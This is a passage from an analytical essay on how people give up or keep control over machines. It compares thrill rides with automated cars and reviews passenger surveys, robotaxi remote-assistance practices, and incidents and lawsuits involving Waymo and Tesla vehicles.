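The surrender dimension is less satisfactory because it puts control over the body and control over the machine on one scale. Benford and colleagues justify this by saying that losing one typically leads to losing the other. But they also report that riders who clung on soon lost control of the spin while keeping control over their bodies for much longer, so a single position on the scale cannot describe both kinds of control.

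### Giving up control and losing it

"Surrender" also seems to cover both choosing to give up control and losing it against one's will. The table compares some people who have little or no control over what their vehicle does next.

| Person | Does she want control now? | Did she agree to be without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Roller coaster rider who is enjoying herself | No | Yes |
| Roller coaster rider who panics on the way up | Yes | Yes, before she boarded |
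| Broncomatic rider whose breath runs out | Yes, but she also wants the contest | Yes |
| Passenger asleep in an automated car | No | Yes |
| Passenger whose car ignores her new route | Yes | Only if she knew it might |

All of them could be near the "involuntary" end of the scale, but only some have a complaint. The two roller coaster riders have the same influence over the train and gave the same consent, but one of them now wants to get off.

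The Broncomatic rider is harder to classify because she loses control unwillingly, while trying to keep it, but would probably be disappointed by a ride that let her win every time. Similarly, a chess player tries not to lose but chooses opponents who might beat her. The rider's loss of control is against her immediate wish but is part of something she wanted to do.

Benford and colleagues could reply that their scale is meant to describe what losing control feels like, not whether anyone has a right to complain. That is reasonable for a ride whose users all volunteered and can end it by letting go, but less so for a vehicle, because its designers need to know whether a passenger is happy to have no control or is trying to get it back.

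### Höök's objections

Kristina Höök, a professor of interaction design at KTH in Stockholm, admired the work but asked why designers would want people to surrender control at all. The framework sets out many combinations of surrender, awareness and looseness, but it does not explain which ones made for a good experience or which journeys were more interesting. She warned that without this explanation, the framework could look like an almost mechanical manipulation of people's autonomy. She wanted the researchers to state the ideals behind their designs.

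Her strongest objection is that the framework does not distinguish a good surrender of control from a bad one, so a car designer cannot use it to decide which to aim for. A thrill is a plausible reason to make someone fight for control of a bronco ride, but a poor reason to do the same to someone commuting to work.

She also thought that the researchers neglected learning, since people's bodies change with practice. That seems only partly fair, because Marshall and colleagues reported how people improved over repeated rides, and the 2020 paper follows a musician from beginner to expert. But her point affects what one can claim about control, because the same rider may control the bronco on a fourth attempt but not on the first, even though the machine is the same.

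Höök also objected that by writing of a tension between mind and body, Benford and colleagues brought back the separation of the two that they had set out to avoid. For her, breathing, emotion and thought are connected processes that sometimes pull in different directions. Both descriptions fit the rider who intends to hold her breath but whose body forces her to breathe, so that the ride spins.

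### Could the framework apply to cars?

Benford and colleagues suggest that their framework could inform the design of autonomous vehicles. They point out that most discussion of autonomous systems starts from what the machine does, whereas they ask what it is like for a person to give up control to it or negotiate with it. But they did not study a vehicle, and they admit that their systems were hardly autonomous in the sense used in artificial intelligence.

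Parts of the framework do apply to automated vehicles. A driver who cannot feel whether the automation is steering has low self-awareness of control, and a stop button that takes two seconds one day and eight another gives loose control. But the framework does not distinguish controlling the brakes from controlling the route, so it also needs something like Michon's levels.

It also raises a problem that ordinary buttons seldom do, because sensors for voice, gaze or breathing can pick up things people do without meaning to. Suppose an automated car braked whenever a passenger gasped. When the child stepped off the kerb, the passenger's gasp might stop the car sooner than her finger could. But she would not have chosen to stop it, just as the nervous passenger who dropped her bag on the stop button had not. She might also gasp at a message on her phone and stop the car on a motorway. Such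 a signal may be useful as evidence of danger, but it would be misleading to call it her control over the brakes.

### Why people enjoy danger

Changing forces on a ride trigger the body's fight-or-flight response, which releases chemicals such as adrenaline and dopamine (Pendrill and Eager, 2020). These chemicals do not explain why a ride is fun, because people also produce adrenaline when they are in real danger and hating it.

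The psychologist Michael Apter proposed that people enjoy high arousal when they have a "protective frame", a feeling that the danger will not harm them. In his example, a loose tiger is terrifying and an empty cage is dull, but a tiger in a cage is exciting. The frame can come from confidence in one's own skill or in other people and equipment, from a sense of being in a safe place, or from watching as a detached observer.

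On this account, control is only one way to feel protected. A skilled go-kart driver may trust her own braking, while a roller coaster rider trusts the bar across her lap, which makes her feel protected by restricting her movement. The physicist Phil Langill makes a related point in a University of Calgary article (2023), saying that designers never make riders truly weightless, because the ride could then no longer control their motion.

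A person can also feel protected when she is not. According to Gizmodo UK's *What Does The Future Hold For the Roller Coaster?* (2018), the first loop-the-loop at Coney Island, in 1901, put riders at risk of whiplash and head injury. They could enjoy the ride only if they did not know this or did not mind. Modern riders have no more control over a loop than those riders did, but engineers have made loops much gentler.

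Apter's idea fits the rider who panics, because she no longer feels safe even though the train is as safe as it was a minute earlier. The idea could be circular, though, if the only evidence that someone had a protective frame is that she enjoyed herself. A researcher could avoid this by asking riders before they board how safe they expect to feel, and checking whether their answers predict who has fun. The idea has limited use for automated cars, because most passengers do not want to be highly aroused, and a commuter who feels protected can use the trip to read.

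### Rides with brakes and steering

An alpine coaster carries people down a hillside on a sled fixed to rails. The rider cannot steer, but she works the brake herself and can go slowly or let the sled run, usually up to about 40 km/h, where the equipment limits her speed. She therefore controls her speed within a range that somebody else has set, much like the hospital patient with the pain pump.

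The brake also gives the sled rider a responsibility that a roller coaster rider does not have, because there may be another sled ahead. If she is travelling at 40 km/h, takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², she needs about 27 metres to stop, so she has to watch the track and keep her distance. If she runs into a family that has stopped to take photographs, she may be to blame. A rider who wants to look at the mountains might therefore prefer not to have the brake.

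Go-kart drivers have more control than roller coaster riders. They steer, accelerate, brake and decide when to overtake, but they can only follow the track back to the start. In Michon's terms, they have operational and tactical control but almost no strategic control. A passenger who asks an automated car to take a shortcut has strategic control but almost no operational or tactical control. People pay for both go-karts and roller coasters, and the same person may enjoy both in one afternoon, so neither ride shows whether customers want control.

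Control is harder to share when several people ride together. Marshall and colleagues imagine letting one person's breathing control a ride for everybody. That person could be the most timid rider, with the others encouraging her, or the bravest, with the others pleading. Thrill Laboratory's *bucking bronco adaptive ride experiment no 1* recounts how Brendan Walker, the artist behind the Broncomatic, invited audience members to control how a bronco bucked and spun. They had to please, scare and then excite the rider, whom they couldn't see. In both set-ups, a rider's experience depends on someone else, as it might in a shared automated car if one passenger could set the speed or driving style for everyone.

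### Who can stop the ride

During the Broncomatic trials, one of the three researchers controlled an emergency button that cut the power. The riders had no such button, but they could hold their breath or let themselves fall onto the mat. Roller coaster riders have neither option. Staff can stop the ride, but they usually can't stop a train just anywhere, because the main brakes are on certain sections of the track. A train between those sections keeps rolling until it reaches the next one.

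One good reason not to give every rider a stop button is that a nervous or mischievous rider could strand a whole train high above the ground. But riders who badly want to get off may try to anyway. *Intensity of Motion and Emotion*, a page of safety advice, warns that people who find a ride unbearable, especially young children, may react in ways that injure themselves or others.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has examined cases in which riders got out of their restraints. Many of these riders seem to have been very young and unlikely to understand the consequences. CPSC's *HF Review of Restraint Failures on Mobile Amusement Rides* suggests that a second restraint could slow a child down and give the operator more time to stop the ride, and that a faster stop would leave the child less time to escape. It is unclear whether either measure would have prevented the accidents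 on record.

Both suggestions assume that the operator is watching. Woodcock's *Rider errors and amusement ride safety* reports observations at three carnivals, where riders made errors in 1.4 per cent of individual rides and operators seldom intervened. The most common errors were leaning out and extending arms or legs against the rules. Some errors may have been too brief or too minor to stop a ride for. But an operator who has the button and is not watching fails Frankfurt's test of being ready to step in, just as an inattentive driver does.

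For the same reason, engineers try not to rely on the operator alone. *A study of the generic safety-integrity requirements of fairground rides*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), shows how to work out a limit on how often a ride's control system may fail dangerously, and does so for three types of ride. Designers can then add measures such as duplicate channels and self-checks to stay within that limit.

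### What a road journey has that a ride lacks

A roller coaster returns its riders to where they got on, so a slow run or a skipped hill may disappoint them but won't make them late. Someone in a car usually wants to get somewhere by a certain time, and a wrong turn can defeat the purpose of the trip. *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, a post by the mapping company HERE, notes that people expect to be able to tell a taxi driver to take another route or pull over, while hardly anyone would try to persuade a bus driver to change course. Bus passengers are closer to roller coaster riders in this respect, though they can still get off at the next stop.

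A roller coaster's track is also closed to outsiders, so everyone the ride could easily injure has bought a ticket or works there. A car shares the road with people who have not agreed to the risk, and a passenger who likes being driven fast cannot accept it on behalf of a child at the kerb. A customer's taste for danger can reasonably do a lot to determine how much risk is acceptable on a ride, but much less on a public road, even if the passenger has no control over the car and wants none.

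An amusement ride follows the same track every time, but a car's route can change because of an accident or a closed bridge. The final route may be unknown when the passenger gets in, so her consent covers less of what follows than a rider's does.

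## Surveys and interviews on what people want to control

Researchers have mostly relied on asking people to find out what passengers in automated cars may want to change during a trip. Many of their questions use the word "control" without specifying a part of the driving, and most respondents have never ridden in a driverless car.

### The steering wheel question

Schoettle and Sivak surveyed 618 licensed drivers in the United States online in April 2016 for *Motorists' Preferences for Different Levels of Vehicle Automation* (2016). They described a completely self-driving vehicle as one that handles everything critical to safety and can travel empty. When asked whether such a vehicle should still have a wheel and pedals "(or some other controls) to enable a driver to take control if desired", 94.5 per cent of respondents said yes. For the 2015 edition, 505 drivers completed the same questionnaire,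 and 96.2 per cent said yes.

Most respondents who wanted a fully self-driving car also wanted these controls so that they could overrule it. When asked what they would prefer in their own vehicle, 15.5 per cent chose complete self-driving. Only 5.5 per cent of the whole sample declined the controls, so at least 64 per cent of those who chose complete self-driving wanted them.

It is less clear what respondents wanted to do with the controls. The question covers steering, accelerating, braking and whatever they take "other controls" to mean. One person may say yes because she wants to be able to swerve round a child, and another because she wants to pull over if she feels sick. A stop button would satisfy the second person but not the first. The question also doesn't mention a price, so someone who would not pay extra for a steering wheel can still answer yes. A manufacturer would learn more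 by offering the same car with and without a steering wheel at different prices.

Schoettle and Sivak asked how people would tell the car their "route or destination", and 38.0 per cent chose a touchscreen and 34.5 per cent voice commands. Half of the respondents under 30 preferred the touchscreen, while those aged 60 or over most often preferred voice commands. The question presupposes that the passenger chooses both the destination and the route, so the answers don't show how many people would mind if the car chose the route for them.

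TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* reports on a larger American survey from the University of Texas, with 8,567 respondents. Three in four wanted to be able to take manual control of an automated vehicle if something went wrong. This is lower than Schoettle and Sivak's 94.5 per cent, but the surveys asked different questions, so the gap doesn't show that people have come to want less control. Someone who only wants to drive for fun could say yes to Schoettle and Sivak's "if desired" without wanting to take over in an emergency. A steering wheel may also help least in an emergency, since a passenger may have only about a second to react.

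About one in four respondents said that, as pedestrians, they would be more willing to step out in front of an automated car than one with a human driver, because they expect the software to stop the car. If they are right, pedestrians have control over whether the car stops, under Dennett's definition.

Most of these answers concern imagined vehicles. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which more than nine in ten American adults said they had never ridden in a driverless car. Respondents may picture their own car with nobody at the wheel, and Horswill and McKenna's video experiment suggests that people's preferences can change when they imagine themselves as the driver. In the Texas survey, TBD National Center found that people who had ridden in an automated vehicle were about three times as likely to feel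 comfortable riding in one alone. The ride may have reassured them, but nervous people are also less likely to take a first ride. Asking the same people before and after their first ride would help separate the two explanations.

### What riders of driverless taxis ask for

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 driverless taxi riders in China in October and November 2025. The riders' experience ranged from one ride to more than a hundred. Deng and He also took 22 rides themselves and kept diaries. The table sorts their findings by function.

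| Function | What riders could do | What they wanted or found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, music and windows | Set them, in some cars by voice | Riders saw this as an advantage over taxis with drivers |
| Destination | Enter it in an app, often from a set of fixed stopping points | To get in and out where it suited them |
| Route | Watch it on a screen | A choice between routes |
| Stops on the way | Nothing | A pause to buy water or collect a friend |
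| Speed and driving style | Nothing | A faster mode for people in a hurry and a smoother one for elderly or pregnant passengers |
| Emergency stop | Call customer service from the screen. Some cars had an SOS button | A button that is easy to find |
| Doors | Unlock them when boarding and leaving | Consistent instructions for opening them in an emergency |

These wishes are much more specific than a wish for "control". In a remark closer to the survey questions, one woman described feeling helpless because she could not intervene if something went wrong. By intervening, she could have meant steering, braking or just reaching somebody who could help.

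Deng and He say that riders who set the temperature and music have "operational control" over the space in the car. These riders had no operational control in Michon's sense, since they could not steer or brake. Deng and He also count the feeling that the car is one's own as part of a sense of agency. One man was too shy to ask human drivers to turn their music down, so he felt freer in a driverless car. But he also had less say over the journey, since a human driver would probably have stopped for a bottle of water if he had asked.

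The complaints about driving style support Terken and Pfleging's guess that passengers may want tactical control, for example when a car waits for minutes at a pedestrian crossing. One of Deng and He's riders recalled a robotaxi that kept giving way to others and stood still for more than 30 minutes. Another sat for ten or twenty minutes while his robotaxi and an oncoming one waited for each other to move. Some passengers clearly want tactical control, but 18 interviews are too few to show how many.

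One rider picked a drop-off point in the app without knowing that a guardrail ran along the road there for 200 metres. When the car stopped, he could see the problem but couldn't ask the car to go a little further, so he had to walk beside the traffic. He had control over the destination only before he had the information he needed, which shows why the timing of a choice can matter.

On one ride, Deng noticed that the car was going abnormally slowly, panicked and wanted to get out. No emergency button was in plain sight, but Deng eventually reached customer service through a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Pony.ai, one of the companies, had put an SOS button above the front passenger seat, but the researchers found nothing there to explain it. The instructions for opening a door in an emergency also conflicted. A safety video told passengers to press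 a release button, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice. EU law requires that passengers be able to request a stop, but such a requirement helps them little if they cannot find the button.

All 18 riders were under 30, and 16 had used the same service, Apollo Go. Many had tried it because of low fares and curiosity. People who refuse to travel without a brake pedal would not have been eligible, because they would never have taken a ride. The riders therefore speak from experience, but they are probably more comfortable giving up control than the general public.

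### Tesla drivers who can take over

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta was a test version of software that steers, accelerates and brakes, including on city streets, while the driver supervises. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, and the driver can override it at any time. Researchers interviewed 103 of its users by video for an average of 78 minutes. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed 99 of these interviews to see whether drivers felt safe when the car tracked their reasons, which is one of the two conditions of meaningful human control.

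The interviewers had not asked about tracking, so Suryana and colleagues inferred it from what drivers said about other things. They used a program to search the transcripts for words about a driving task, such as "brake", or "lane" together with "change". The program kept a passage if a word about safety or trust, such as "relax" or "rely", followed within 20 words. The researchers left out "steer" because it often appeared only in "steering wheel", and used terms for lane changing and lane keeping to cover steering instead. They then read the passages and judged whether the car had done what the driver expected and how the driver felt about it.

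Each table cell gives the number of mentions in which the car met the driver's expectations, followed by the number in which it did not.

| Driving task | Felt safe | Felt unsafe | Trusted the system | Lacked trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 / 2 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Braking | 19 / 7 | 0 / 21 | 8 / 2 | 1 / 5 |
| Changing lanes | 9 / 4 | 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Keeping in lane | 11 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

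In the cases where drivers mentioned safety, they felt safe all 41 times the car did what they expected. When it did not, they felt unsafe 37 times and safe 13 times. Most of these 13 cases concerned braking or lane changes.

Drivers often felt safe about braking because they could correct the car. One kept a foot on the accelerator to override any sudden braking, and said "That's how I feel very safe". Another braked manually when the car approached a stop sign too fast, and had never felt unsafe. These drivers valued standby control over the pedals and used it often enough to know it worked.

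The lane-change cases are harder to interpret. One driver's car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues count this as a failure to track the driver's reasons. But if the driver wanted to arrive sooner, the car's choice suited that more distant reason better than the driver's own judgement would have. They also count a failure where a driver liked how the car kept its indicator on throughout a lane change, though it is unclear which expectation the car failed to meet. Reclassifying these two cases would reduce the number of lane changes that felt safe but counted as failures from four to two.

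Suryana and colleagues also conclude that drivers felt unsafe when the car behaved unexpectedly in potentially dangerous situations, such as when it accelerated too slowly to join a motorway. This conclusion may be partly circular, because a driver who felt unsafe is more likely to describe the situation as dangerous. The researchers recommend adding vehicle data, which could provide a separate measure of the danger.

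*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same interviews to examine four safety features, including emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. It compares what drivers said about each feature with Tesla's description of it. This time, whenever a feature had not worked as described, the driver's view of it was negative.

This result seems to conflict with the earlier one because the two analyses define failure differently. In the first, a car failed if it braked later than its driver liked, which an attentive driver can correct. In the second, failures included the emergency brake coming on for no reason or not reacting to debris in the road. Drivers rely on that brake most when they have not seen the danger, so being able to take over reassures them less. Drivers could also dislike features that worked as Tesla described.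 One felt unsafe because the car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles.

The drivers' sense of safety depended partly on being ready to take over, but they were more ready in some modes than in others. Several said they were more alert with Full Self-Driving Beta than with Autopilot, Tesla's older system, because they trusted Autopilot more. One rested his hands under the wheel on the motorway and jiggled it whenever the car prompted him. If trust makes people less ready to intervene, a driver can stop watching closely enough to take over and still feel safe because she thinks she could.

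Some drivers were happy to give up one kind of control to gain another. One distrusted Autopilot's choice of lanes but grew confident after an update let the driver confirm each change, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Another driver, who is blind on the right side, doubted they could drive through Atlanta without Autopilot. Letting the car keep its lane gave that driver more choice of where to go.

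These drivers were not typical. The researchers recruited them mainly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had selected them for the test partly by their safety scores. People who volunteer to test unfinished driving software may mind its mistakes less than other drivers do.

### The same person on different trips

Stayton and colleagues interviewed the participants in the Nissan simulator after their drives and found that they had no general preference about control either, because their answers depended on the trip. Several were more willing to trust the car with their own safety than with that of friends or family, and one would switch the automation off if his partner were with him. A keen motorcyclist wanted to drive when it was fun and to make phone calls when she was stuck in traffic. A single survey question about whether she wants control will record only one of these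 answers.

Most of the participants were interns or employees of the company and its partners, and they knew they could not crash. Their remarks about real roads are therefore guesses, but their behavior in the simulator is direct evidence of how people treat standby control. The only takeovers were near the construction zone and the accident. Some participants took over there immediately, some waited first, and others left all the driving to the system.

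The remote supervisor made taking over socially awkward. One participant hesitated because "somebody else is in charge of my car" and felt uneasy about taking away the supervisor's job. The wheel worked and he knew how to use it, but he wasn't sure he was allowed to. Another participant never thought about the supervisor and would presumably have said that the car got past the obstacle by itself.

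### The people behind an "autonomous" car

Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) interviewed some 50 developers, researchers and other stakeholders, mostly in Europe and North America, between 2019 and 2021 for *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles*. They argue that promoters of automated vehicles conflate three ideas of autonomy: a traveller freed from driving, a vehicle that drives itself, and a technology that develops beyond human direction. The first two can conflict, as Stayton and colleagues also observed.

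Tennant and Stilgoe use the word "attachments" for the people, objects and institutions that a supposedly independent car relies on. At the time, most companies testing on public roads still used safety drivers, and people in the industry joked that you could recognise a driverless car by the two people in the front. Other workers were out of sight. One mapping specialist mentioned a team of 100 people in India who labelled sensor data. Where companies had removed the safety driver, remote operators helped with difficult situations.

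The cars also depended on their surroundings. A former employee of one company said that a car stopped because a windstorm had tilted a traffic light, which no longer matched the car's map. Another interviewee said that software trained on white lines can come to rely on them. Passengers in such cars therefore also depend on mapmakers and road crews, though they may think they have handed control only to a machine.

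Driverless taxis have spread since these interviews, and Deng and He report that Apollo Go had provided 17 million rides by November 2025. But a remote safety driver still had to stop Deng's car. Survey questions that offer a choice between manual control and automation leave out the remote operator. Some of the Nissan participants trusted the supervisor more than they trusted themselves, while others preferred software to a stranger, so mentioning the remote operator could change people's answers in either direction.

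The attachments also limit the choice of destination, the one decision that nearly everyone leaves to the passenger. Some of Tennant and Stilgoe's interviewees hoped that enough data would eventually let a car cope anywhere. Others planned to map and master one area at a time, so a passenger can only choose places inside the area the company has mapped. A third group wanted to make the roads simpler for the cars. If a city simplified only some streets, its road planners would help decide where passengers could go.

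## Incidents and court cases with automated cars

Passengers seldom notice the people behind a driverless car until something goes wrong. They then have reason to ask who could have changed the car's speed, path, route or destination, how quickly, and whether anyone tried, and a court may ask the same questions if somebody dies.

### What passengers can change in a driverless taxi

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, a passenger can start the ride, set the temperature and music, call support, and tap "Pull over" to end the trip early. The car then looks for a safe place to stop, unless she cancels the request. She may not use any other controls, including the steering wheel. Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026) reports that passengers in Waymo's Ojai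 cars can also ask a voice assistant to pull over.

The passenger has more say over where the car goes. In a statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo says that riders can alter the car's course at any time by changing their destination or adding stops. A passenger who wants a shortcut could add a stop along it, though neither option lets her choose the road directly.

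The company can also change the destination. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short?* relays the story of a man whose ride Waymo ended early because its staff had learned of a planned protest. Support told him to get another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". He walked back to his hotel with his wife, who has difficulty walking long distances.

"Pull over" resembles the slow stop button in the case of the child, except that the delay varies because the car first has to find a place to stop. In *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, Potter retells the British broadcaster's account of a ride in Texas in a Cybercab, Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Clarkson says the car ran red lights and kept driving after reaching his destination. This is one passenger's story from a newspaper column. If it is accurate, he controlled where the car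 went but not when he could get out.

A passenger can also get stuck in an automated car after it has stopped. Estado de Minas' *Passageira fica presa em táxi que dirige sozinho* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco who could not open the door of her Waymo when she arrived. A support agent asked whether she had pulled the handle twice and, when she said she had, unlocked the car remotely.

### Two cars that drove in circles

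In December 2024, Mike Johns took a Waymo from Scottsdale, Arizona, to the airport in Phoenix. The car circled a car park eight times by his count. He did not call for help. Waymo called him after a notification that the car might have a routing problem, according to ABC Action News' *Airline passenger gets stuck in self-driving taxi as it drove in circles*. Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, reports that the agent said they had no way to control the car but were "trying to pull it over", and told him to use his app. Johns thought the problem was between Waymo and the car, not his phone.

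Johns, the passenger, and Waymo disagree about who stopped the car from circling. In Fox Business' *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot*, the company says its support team stopped it and that he lost just over five minutes. ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) reports his claim that he worked out the fix himself. Both accounts could be partly right if he tapped something in the app while the support agent was sending her own request. The car's log would show which command arrived first. Johns first wrote that he missed his flight, but he caught it, and the Los Angeles Times corrected its story, *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025). Waymo did not charge him and says it has fixed the software.

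Johns said afterwards that "the car is still in control". That was true of its operational control, since it steered round the same bends repeatedly without hitting anything, but its route got him no nearer to the airport. He also wondered whether to jump into the driver's seat and whether he could control the car from there. The seat had a steering wheel in front of it, but Waymo's rules forbade him to use it and he did not know if it would respond. He was in a worse position than a participant in the Nissan simulator, who hesitated to take over because he was not sure he was allowed to.

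In October 2026 David Moss had a similar experience in a Cybercab in Austin, Texas, according to Sözcü's *'Bizi otoparka hapsetti' Tesla'nın sürücüsüz taksisi yolcuyu esir aldı*. Roadworks had closed the usual exit from a car park, and the car circled for about seven minutes. Moss could not change its route. Construction workers tried to clear a way by having a parked car moved, but this did not help, and they could not drive the Cybercab out because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Only Tesla's support staff, who were in an office elsewhere, could do anything about the route. They reset the system, and the car drove on about seven minutes later.

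### Is remote assistance control?

Companies call the work of such staff "remote assistance". When a car encounters something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a question to a person at a screen, who answers it or suggests a path. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) takes the position that these staff advise the car but do not control it. The car decides whether to use the advice, and the staff do not watch any car continuously. About 70 of them are on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

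In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff can do. Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, replied that its staff can offer information and advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody responds to a lorry's request, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as leaving the motorway. May Mobility, Nuro and Zoox also wrote that their staff do not drive the vehicles. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but told the senator that nobody had used it outside training.

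Tesla gives its staff more power. According to its letter, they can change a car's path or destination, unlock its doors, restart its system and nudge it forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves at up to 10 mph, provided it is moving at no more than 2 mph when they take over. This fits Moss's account, since a restart and perhaps a new route got his car moving again.

In Michon's terms, someone who changes a car's destination has strategic control, and someone who suggests a path round an obstacle influences a tactical decision. Tesla's staff also have operational control, but only at about the speed of a bicycle. When Waymo says that its staff have no control, it means that they do not steer or brake. Its critics often use the word more broadly. Representative Buddy Carter (2026) wrote to the Transportation Secretary about "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines,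 a term that suggests they drive the cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is more careful. It accepts that such staff generally do not steer, brake or accelerate, but concludes that they "command significant power" over the cars.

Both descriptions can be true, because a person can influence a car without steering it. In remote assistance, the person recommends and the computer decides, which reverses level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The person's control depends on how often the car requests help and whether a different answer would change what it does. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies. None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot check how much the cars rely on that help.

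Markey's office also criticises the delay on the connection. Average one-way delays range from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the office cites research suggesting that 300 can make remote driving dangerous. The companies reply that the delay matters less when the car does the driving. They seem to be right, but the person's thinking time is a bigger limit. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. At 50 km/h a car covers only 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but an agent who took five seconds to answer could not save the child, just as the passenger with the slow button could not. Waymo says that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions.

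There are also complaints about who does the remote work. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing that some of its agents are in the Philippines. About half of Waymo's agents work there, and those agents hold local driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo answers that it trains them on local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to a team in the United States. Senator Markey wants federal standards for location, delay and qualifications.

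### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reported its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This is illegal in Texas, but it did not cause a crash.

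The agent did not touch the steering or the brakes, so Waymo can say that the car was driving. But if a "Yes" would have kept the car where it was, the agent controlled whether it went, though only because the car had sent a question. The NTSB has established the order of events but not yet the probable cause. The software may have contributed, since Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo had traced earlier incidents to a fault that could make a car stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software in November 2025, said its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers, and declined the Texas authorities' request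 to suspend its service.

Markey's office treats the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. This is fair if the investigation confirms that the car relied on the agent's answer. The office also asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan and a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same bus. A simpler explanation is that the agent misread the scene or pressed the wrong button. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and the Waymo had been the first to stop.

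According to the NTSB, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent became involved only after the collision, calling the emergency services and later giving the car directions to the kerb. At 17 mph a car covers 7.6 metres every second, so the outcome for the student depended on the car's own braking.

### When people outside the car decide

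Passengers can also lose control to strangers. The Los Angeles Times mentions pedestrians who harass riders by blocking a driverless taxi's path. In Dennett's sense, such a pedestrian controls whether the car moves. The rider can enter a new destination, but the car cannot set off while its path is blocked, and tapping "Pull over" would keep her near the pedestrian.

Some riders told Jalopnik that they felt powerless. Waymo replies that riders can talk to its support staff at any time and can reach the emergency services through the app, which also alerts those staff. Neither option moves the car, whereas a human taxi driver might reverse or edge forward to get away from people blocking it. Designers still have good reason not to let a passenger order the car forward at a person. She might misjudge the threat, and the same braking that lets a bully hold the car also protects a child in its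 path. The people who block the car are to blame for trapping her, but a company that knows about the problem should still plan how she can get away.

Estado de Minas relays a television report from June 2026 about Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove past cones and lights into roadworks on a Californian motorway and sped up. Highway patrol officers followed it, shouting "Stop Waymo". They had the authority to stop it, but shouting did not work, and the car left the roadworks and drove on into a residential area. After seven such cases in the San Francisco Bay Area in one day, Waymo recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars and restricted their use of motorways while it made changes.

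### The driver who dropped his phone

In the two fatal cases, somebody was in the driver's seat. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

In principle, McGee had control over everything in Michon's scheme. He was using some of that control, because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's choice of speed. He also had a brake pedal but was not ready to press it. With the one-second reaction and firm braking assumed earlier, an alert driver at that speed needs about 83 metres to stop. A driver who looks down for three seconds travels that far before looking up.

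Tesla blames the distracted driver and denies that its system was at fault, according to Hoodline (2026). In August 2025 a jury found the company 33 per cent responsible. Parameter reports that the award against Tesla was $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. The company asked for a new trial or a smaller award, but the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

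Tesla's 33 per cent is a share of the responsibility, not of the control. Nobody at Tesla could have braked the car that evening, but the company could decide, long before, how the car would respond to a driver who was not looking. Tesla may therefore be right that McGee was controlling the speed, but that would not refute the case against it.

Its supporters have a stronger argument about what the law may demand. In a July 2026 brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups object to a duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry, and to the size of the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also asked the appeal court to reverse the judgment. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending. It is hard to say how the car should have been designed. A car that followed the two rules in Lucy's case would have ignored McGee when he pressed the accelerator,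 because doing so conflicted with his wish to get home safely. But if its sensors misread the danger, the same car might ignore a driver who accelerates to get clear of a level crossing.

### The test driver in Tempe

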